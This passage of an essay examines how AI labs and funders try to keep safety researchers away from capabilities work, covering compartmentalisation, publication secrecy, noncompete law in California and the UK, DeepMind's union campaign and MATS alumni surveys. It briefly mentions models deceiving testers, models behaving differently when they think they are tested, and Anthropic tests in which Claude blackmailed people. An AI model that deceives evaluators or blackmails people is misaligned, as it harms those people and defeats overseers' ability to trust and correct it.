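At level 2, someone who breaks into Dr. Chen's account gets her team's files and the summary, but not the recipe. That protection takes little more than a manager's time. Work starts to slow down at level 3. At level 4, the company restricts foreign travel, reviews what employees post online, requires them to report certain relationships, and bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems. At level 5, nobody works on the protected ideas from home, and some staff may have to live on site. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether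 protecting the ideas was worth the expense.

Compartmentalizing information is a particular problem for safety staff. A summary is enough for a researcher who needs one fact about the training recipe, but one investigating why a model has started to deceive its testers may need the recipe, the data and the training logs together. She can't ask for only the relevant detail because she doesn't yet know which one it is. A strict need-to-know rule would keep her from the information she needs unless the lab gave safety investigators broad access, which would make them especially valuable targets for spies.

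Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI coding tool with access to the whole codebase may show an employee material from a compartment she isn't supposed to see. At a company where a model writes most of the code, need-to-know rules have to cover the model's access too.

### What insiders say about the cost

Thomas Kwa worked with Soares on a small research team at MIRI and later concluded that the team had been too secretive. The secrecy came from a worry that Soares's way of thinking was useful for both alignment and capabilities, and that it might spread to OpenAI through other alignment researchers if the team discussed its work with them.

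Kwa later made a rough estimate of this risk. He thought there was a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. Assuming it was, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if members talked to many people without publishing. The chance of harm was therefore about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. While working on the project, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples both results. He came to think that the team hadn't had enough evidence for its fears and should have shared more.

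Small changes in such estimates can reverse the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful project does 10 units of good and a leak to the capabilities labs does 5 units of harm. Talking widely instead of carefully raises the chance of a leak by about 5 percentage points, which adds a quarter of a unit of expected harm. Talking widely would then be worthwhile if the extra feedback raised the team's chance of success by 3 points. On Kwa's earlier estimates, the feedback would have to raise it by nearly 8 points. He noted how hard it is to distinguish a 10% chance from a 1% chance here, so a team could easily choose the wrong policy.

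Soares replied that he had never been confident his ideas would speed up capabilities, only that they might. He also explained that members owed their confidentiality to the team's leader and his judgement, not to Soares, and conceded that some of them may not have known this. This confusion was itself a drawback of the arrangement. Kwa found it hard to discuss the risk because Soares relied on intuitions he couldn't turn into an argument Kwa could check. Another participant in the discussion had heard from several people who found MIRI's confidentiality norms harmful, in some cases close to paralysing.

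Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an anonymous former OpenAI employee who recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff that checked papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would come across. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this had since changed.

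*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects accounts from other insiders, who disagree about how bad the problem is. Leo Gao reported that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, though he cautioned that colleagues might find it harder than he does to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. A senior researcher at Anthropic said colleagues are generally very free to publish, and that teams often weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of publishing it. The post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

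These accounts are good evidence that publication review has sometimes discouraged safety work at OpenAI, but not of how often, because the witnesses worked on different teams in different years. Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, and current employees have reason to be tactful. Kwa's experience comes from one small team with an unusual adviser, so it may not be typical of a company of several thousand people. A lab could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety papers its reviewers delayed, changed or refused, though the count would leave out projects that researchers never started.

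### Who gains from a secret

Critics of secrecy think it often protects the company more than the public. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls the practice "safety hoarding". A lab may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or hope to comply with a future law sooner than its rivals. It may also hide a safeguard that is too expensive to use, to avoid questions about why it doesn't use it. Other labs may then release models that the hidden work could have made safer, and outside researchers may repeat experiments that a lab finished long ago.

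The post acknowledges that much of this is speculative, and that lack of time may explain most unpublished work. But there is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where employees told interviewers that their companies treat safety data as a competitive advantage. Openness can also hurt a lab. One reader recalled that when Anthropic published tests in which Claude blackmailed people, many news articles treated the behaviour as a problem specific to Claude.

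The case for secrecy is that a published paper helps every lab that reads it, including the least careful, and nobody can take it back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a method that cuts the computing power needed by a fifth equals roughly two and a half months of progress, which a rival could gain by reading the paper. But secrecy only delays a rival until it finds the method itself or hires someone who knows it, so a paper with a large benefit to safety may still be worth publishing.

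The case for secrecy is much weaker for findings that help nobody train a stronger model, such as evidence that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Other labs need this evidence, critics need it to judge the company's claims, and a capabilities team would learn little from it. A lab has better reasons to hold back a working method for defeating a released model's safeguards, since anyone could use it immediately. In many cases, a lab can publish the problem and the test for it while leaving out the training details.

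Scalable oversight is harder to divide in this way because it overlaps so much with capabilities work. A trusted intermediary, such as the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, could decide which parts to release. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information through the forum about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public terms don't appear to cover the techniques that would fix these problems. Sharing a dual-use technique only among the leading labs would also give it to the companies best able to exploit it.

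A lab that withholds a finding because it would accelerate AI has judged that the finding would be dangerous if others had it. The lab may believe that it can use the finding more safely than others would, but it also has a product to improve. The decision to withhold would be a good time for someone outside the product teams to ask whether the lab should use the finding at all. Neither Conjecture's policy nor Anthropic's published account of its research requires anyone to ask this.

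## Contracts and the next job

A lab can keep a training method unpublished, but the researcher who developed it may join a rival and remember most of it. Labs usually respond with contracts, which courts can enforce, unlike pledges. But contracts limit safety staff less firmly than they appear to. California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, almost never lets anyone enforce a promise about a person's next job. The company usually holds the right to enforce the other promises, and it may profit when a researcher breaks them.

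### Four contract terms

| Term | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only duty while employed | The researcher | The employer | The employer can drop it at any time |
| Right to refuse capabilities work | The employer | The researcher | She may not dare to use it |
| Confidentiality after leaving | The former employee | The former employer | General skill, and the lab's own use of the secret |
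| Noncompete | The former employee | The former employer | Capabilities work at the old lab, or after the term ends |

Suppose a researcher's contract says she will do only alignment work, and after 18 months her manager asks her to help rescue a reinforcement learning run that is behind schedule. She made that promise to the lab, which has no reason to sue her for doing what it asked. She and the lab can also agree to change the contract at any time. A safety-only duty therefore helps a lab whose alignment staff keep moving to more glamorous projects, but it doesn't protect staff when the lab itself wants them to do other work.

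A right to refuse capabilities work is a promise by the lab that the researcher can hold it to. The clause has to name someone other than her manager to decide what counts as capabilities work, and it has to protect her job if she refuses. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so without that protection a lab could let her refuse and then fire her. Even with it, a court would be more likely to award her money than to make the lab keep her.

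Confidentiality terms stop a former employee from handing over particular secrets but not from using the skills she gained at the lab, and the line between the two is hard to police. Even if she never mentions her old lab's training recipe, she may save her new lab months by knowing which approaches failed.

A noncompete avoids that problem by keeping her away from competitors altogether, but it applies whatever work she would do there. It would bar a safety researcher from leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic's alignment team, but not from moving to the team that trains Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. This suits the lab, which loses when her skills help a rival and gains when they help its own products, but it makes a noncompete a poor way to limit dangerous capabilities.

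### Giving the right to someone else

A charity that funds a safety post could set a condition that it will stop paying if the employer moves the researcher to other work. This could work at a university or a nonprofit, but frontier labs pay their own staff, so a charity has little to withhold from them.

A trust might do better. Anthropic already has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, though it has no publicly known role in individual job assignments. A lab could promise a body like this to keep a given number of posts free of capabilities work and to ask the trustees before moving anyone out of them. The trustees would need a list of the posts, a record of every transfer and a private way for staff to reach them. They might never need to go to court, because a company that values its reputation for safety would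 not want them to announce that it had broken its promise.

A union could hold the right for a whole group, which would help people who are afraid to complain alone. But its members might include engineers who do capabilities work and would expect it to protect their jobs too, so a union is more likely to win each member a right to refuse that work than to win a ban on it.

### California and the rest of the United States

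California's Business and Professions Code section 16600 voids every contract that restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. For example, someone who sells a company can agree not to compete with the buyer.

Suppose a safety researcher at a San Francisco lab has promised not to do capabilities work anywhere for two years after she leaves. The lab could argue that the promise doesn't shut her out of her profession because she can still do safety research, but that would probably fail, since courts must strike out employment noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" they are. The lab might then argue that the promise isn't a noncompete, since it would apply equally at a university that competes with nobody, but California's statute isn't limited to noncompetes. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California*, a legal guide, cites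 a 2015 case in which a federal appeals court ruled that a lower court had wrongly treated a settlement's limits on a doctor's future work as outside the statute.

Making the promise to a trust or a funder wouldn't help, since the section covers every contract of this kind. It applies even when the restrained person never signed, so two labs couldn't impose the restriction by agreement between themselves either. A trust would do better to bind the lab, for example by having it promise to keep ten alignment posts free of capabilities work. That promise restricts how the lab assigns its staff, but the researchers can still leave for any job. California's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are valid if they are reasonable, a much easier test to pass.

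A duty to work only on safety is also more likely to be enforceable while the researcher is still employed at the lab. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, section 16600 leaves in place the duties that employees owe an employer while they work there.

Federal law adds little. In May 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a rule that would have banned new noncompetes for workers nationwide. A Texas court set the rule aside before it took effect, finding that the agency lacked the authority to issue it and had acted arbitrarily. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) records that the agency dropped its appeals in September 2025 and formally removed the rule in February 2026. The agency still intends to challenge noncompetes case by case, according to Weil's *FTC Walks Away from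 Rulemaking*.

The answer therefore depends on the state. Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026) explains that Colorado allows noncompetes for highly paid workers if they protect trade secrets and are no broader than necessary. A lab there could perhaps keep a former employee off a rival's pretraining team for a while, but only if it showed that its trade secrets were at risk. Washington State, by contrast, will void all noncompetes from 30 June 2027, including those already signed, according to National Law Review's *The Noncompete Map is Splintering*.

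### The United Kingdom

UK courts presume that a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer shows that it is reasonable. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Government Signals Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026), the clause must be no wider than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information, customer relationships or a stable workforce.

The San Francisco researcher's two-year promise would probably be unenforceable in London too, for a different reason. It is meant to protect the public from dangerous AI, which isn't a business interest of the employer. Courts do consider the public interest, but as a test the employer must meet in addition to showing a business interest. Two years is also too long. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) notes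 that courts are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

A lab could redraft the researcher's promise to bar her from pretraining work at three named competitors for six months, because she knows its unpublished methods. A court might well enforce that. But the clause would then cover only the knowledge the lab wants to keep from its rivals, and only the lab could decide whether to sue. A funder seeking to enforce the same promise would find the test harder to meet, because it would have no training secrets or customers to protect.

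A breach is hard to prove anywhere. A former employer can easily learn that a researcher has joined a rival, but her work there is secret. If she says she is building safety tests, her old lab would have to show that the tests are improving the rival's model, and people in the field disagree about such cases.

UK law on noncompetes may soon change. Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised on 9 October 2026 to restrict them. The law currently sets no maximum length for noncompetes, doesn't ban them below any salary, and doesn't require employers to pay people while they wait. A previous government announced a three-month limit in 2023 but never legislated. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026) expects the detailed plans in early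 2027. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the government hasn't decided whether the new law will affect existing contracts.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority favours banning noncompetes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. Frontier researchers are very well paid, so most would still face noncompetes under that plan, though shorter ones. A complete ban would put London in much the same position as San Francisco.

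Even a void clause can deter people who think it will be enforced. The Department for Business and Trade cites a poll in which about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete. Someone who loses in court usually pays the other side's costs too, so many people would rather comply than risk a lawsuit. A lab or funder could exploit this by writing a no-capabilities clause that it knows is void, but an open pledge would be a more honest way to make people hesitate before taking capabilities work.

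### Google DeepMind's noncompetes and the right to refuse

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using noncompetes of up to a year for some UK staff and paying them while they waited. Some people who worked on Gemini reportedly had to wait six months. Google replied that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that employees were contacting him in despair about how to escape. It is unclear from these accounts how many safety researchers have such terms, or whether DeepMind has changed them since.

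A year-long noncompete protects DeepMind's secrets well, because rivals may have found most of what a researcher knew by the time it ends. But it also keeps someone who wants to do safety research at another lab idle for that year.

DeepMind's London staff have sought a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the right to refuse among their demands. They also wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, restore its old promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and create an independent ethics body.

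Computer Weekly adds that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind backed the move, though that figure is less impressive without the number of members. According to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, the company replied that staff had held no vote to unionise.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. A CWU official complained that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff on both sides. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December a vote among about 1,200 employees was approaching.

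Winning the ballot may not get staff the right to refuse projects. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects people work on. UK law supports something close to this. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the law requires bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. The staff would then have to persuade DeepMind to discuss the right to refuse, perhaps by threatening to leave or strike. Their bargaining position is strong, since experienced researchers are scarce and Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them.

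If they succeed, the agreement would still need careful drafting. UK collective agreements usually take legal effect through each employee's contract, so the right should appear there. The organisers told Steinhorn that their main concerns are automated killing and surveillance. A clause limited to military projects would let someone refuse to adapt Gemini for a targeting system, but not refuse to improve its reasoning, even though the military may use the improved model. The May demands are worded more broadly and could cover capabilities work that a researcher objects to on moral grounds.

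The campaign has also produced something very close to a collective refusal of capabilities work. Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would decline work expected to substantially improve core products such as Gemini. They would do this to win concessions on military contracts rather than because they think stronger models are dangerous in themselves, but the lab would lose the same work either way.

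Researchers whose contracts forbid criticism can't warn anyone about what they refused to do. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before resigning from DeepMind over its military work, published an employment contract with a clause that bars staff for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays a Washington Post report that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause. Some doubted that a court would uphold it but thought it was meant to intimidate people. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend the existing contracts. Liguori compared the terms of other frontier labs and found none as restrictive, though that is her own research.

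### What noncompetes do to technical careers

Michigan provided an unusually good test of how noncompetes affect job changes. The state had long refused to enforce them, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming competition law. "Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment", a 2009 paper by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, followed inventors through patent records and counted a move when someone's next patent belonged to a different company. It compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that continued to refuse to enforce noncompetes, to separate the effect of the repeal from nationwide changes in job-hopping.

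Mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, so about 92 inventors moved for every 100 who otherwise would have. The effect is modest partly because the average includes inventors who had never signed a noncompete. The fall was larger among inventors with skills specific to one firm and those in narrow technical fields. Patent records don't show job changes by inventors who never patent again.

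Safety researchers often specialize narrowly and have few possible employers, so they may resemble the inventors who were most affected. Noncompetes can also push people out of their field. For "The Firm Strikes Back" (2011), Marx interviewed 52 randomly chosen patent holders in speech recognition and surveyed 1,029 engineers from various industries. Nearly half of the engineers had been asked to sign a noncompete. Those who had signed were more likely to take what Marx calls a career detour, leaving their technical field against their wishes to avoid a lawsuit.

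A noncompete that keeps safety researchers out of the field could be a serious loss to safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 safety researchers leave their labs in a year, of whom 50 want to do safety work at a rival, 20 want to do capabilities work at a rival, and 30 are going elsewhere. A one-year noncompete that everyone obeys delays 50 researcher-years of safety work and 20 of capabilities work. If a tenth of the people who have to wait never return to AI, the field also permanently loses five safety researchers and two capabilities researchers. The noncompete looks worse as the share of leavers who want to do safety work grows.

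The loss would be smaller if people spent the wait at nonprofits or government institutes, which don't compete with the labs. Some critics of the labs would consider that an improvement. This would only work if those places had vacancies and the contract didn't treat them as competitors.

Other research has found similar effects on movement. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which stronger enforcement of noncompetes made employees stay longer, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs, and join fewer young start-ups. A 2021 study found that enforcement reduced earnings by as much as 4%. Labs might also value noncompetes because employers invest more in people who can't easily take their skills to a rival. Moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training. The evidence on innovation is mixed, so noncompetes may not slow AI overall.

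### Where safety researchers go

The best-known figures on careers come from MATS, a training programme that surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 72 who replied (46% of those eligible), 1.4% described their work as AI capabilities. MATS later added an erratum to its analysis, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

The 1.4% result comes from one reply out of 72. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 eligible alumni, so about 85 didn't answer. The share for the whole group depends almost entirely on what those 85 were doing.

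| Assumed share of non-respondents in capabilities work | Resulting share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 1.4%, the same as respondents | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 25% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 27.7% |

Alumni who had gone into capabilities work may have been less keen to tell a safety programme about it, so the true figure was probably above 1.4%. It is very unlikely to have been a majority, because even to reach half, about 91% of the alumni who didn't reply would have had to be in capabilities work.

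The respondents also classified their own work. Someone who improves RLHF at a frontier lab could sincerely call it alignment, though Leo Gao's pledge would rule it out. If five more of the 72 had jobs like that, the share among respondents would be 8.3%. A survey could reduce this problem by asking what people do, such as training reward models or building tests, and having someone else classify the answers.

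Newer figures don't settle the question. In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that it had trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. If the 80% figure covers all 446 fellows, nearly 90 are doing something else. MATS didn't break down what they do, so they could be students, civil servants or capabilities engineers.

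A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies, 106 of which MATS analysed by cohort. Across those cohorts, about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. At least three quarters must therefore have been counted in both groups, perhaps because a lab's safety team fits either one. The published results show where respondents work but not what they do there, and they include no figure for capabilities work. MATS warns that the survey attracted its more engaged and successful alumni.

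All these numbers come from the programme, which needs good results to attract donors and applicants. An outsider could check them by looking up the current job of everyone on the public list of past fellows and having two people who don't know the programme's figures classify each job. Work at a secretive lab would still be hard to classify, but the check would include people who ignore surveys.

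### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to automate all work. All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu had helped found. Mechanize does capabilities work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can learn office and programming tasks, and it sells these reinforcement learning environments to AI companies.

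Many people who cared about AI risk were angry. Epoch had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Critics thought donors had paid for research to help society prepare for AI, and that Epoch's staff had then used their expertise and reputation to speed AI up. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised their earlier work but thought automating most human labour would be a great loss for most people.

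The founders disagreed with the premise. Besiroglu argued that full automation would produce enormous growth and much higher living standards, and that people whose wages fell could live on investments, rents and welfare payments. In a later essay, the company argued that technologies arrive when the conditions for them are in place, so full automation will come whatever any one group decides. This is an unusually confident version of the argument that someone else will do the work anyway. If that argument is right, Mechanize adds little danger, but it also does little to bring forward the benefits its founders hope for.

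Hardly any contract could have stopped Mechanize's founders from leaving Epoch to start the company. Epoch published most of its research, so confidentiality terms had little to protect. It didn't sell training environments, so Mechanize wasn't a competitor in the usual sense, and California would have voided a noncompete anyway. A duty to do only safety work would have ended when the founders left. A pledge against capabilities work would have stopped them only if they had been willing to sign it, and some of them had already argued publicly that fears of AI catastrophe were exaggerated. For that reason, and because Epoch was a forecasting institute more than a safety group, Mechanize is not a good example of people abandoning their principles for money.

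A funder could have read those arguments and refused to pay for their work, but an institute that employs only people who fear AI will produce less credible forecasts, and its staff will learn to keep their doubts to themselves. Funders of forecasting probably have to accept that some of the people they support will draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. Funders have less reason to accept this when they pay to train people specifically for safety research.

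### What programmes and funders can require

A training programme has most control over whom it admits. For its tenth programme, in summer 2026, MATS chose about 120 fellows from roughly 2,200 applicants. It ranked applicants to its empirical track by a score in which research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Half of the technical execution score was for machine learning engineering. MATS also gave more weight to experience close to its research areas, asked applicants about their motivation and let mentors make the final choice. But the score mostly measures abilities that a capabilities team would also want, and it doesn't measure whether an applicant intends to stay in safety.

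A programme could ask applicants which jobs they would turn down, and whether they would object if it published where its fellows end up. This would be more useful than a general question about commitment, which wouldn't reveal much because applicants would soon learn which answer the programme wanted. Answering these questions wouldn't bind anyone, though like a pledge it might make some applicants hesitate later.

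Conditions on funding are easier to enforce. A funder can pay only for an agreed safety project, release the grant in stages and stop if the work changes, but it loses this influence after the last payment. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing and meals for 12 weeks. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months, which gives the programme a natural point to review their work.

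Some funders might want grantees to repay their funding if they later take a capabilities job, but requiring this would be legally risky in California. According to Mayer Brown, since January 2026 state law has banned many employment terms that make workers repay an employer or training provider when they leave, and an affected worker can recover at least $5,000. The ban might not apply to grantees, because a fellowship may not count as employment and repayment would be triggered by taking a new job rather than by leaving. Section 16600 could still apply, because a penalty for taking lawful work restrains people from doing it. Washington's new law will cover terms that make someone repay compensation for taking lawful work.

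Repayment would also be a weak deterrent. A former fellow who earned $500,000 a year at a frontier lab would earn the equivalent of the $27,000 stipend and computing budget in less than three weeks, before tax. The lab could also cover the repayment with a signing bonus. A sum large enough to change her mind would deter honest applicants too, especially those without savings, who couldn't risk a debt that depends on someone else's definition of capabilities work.
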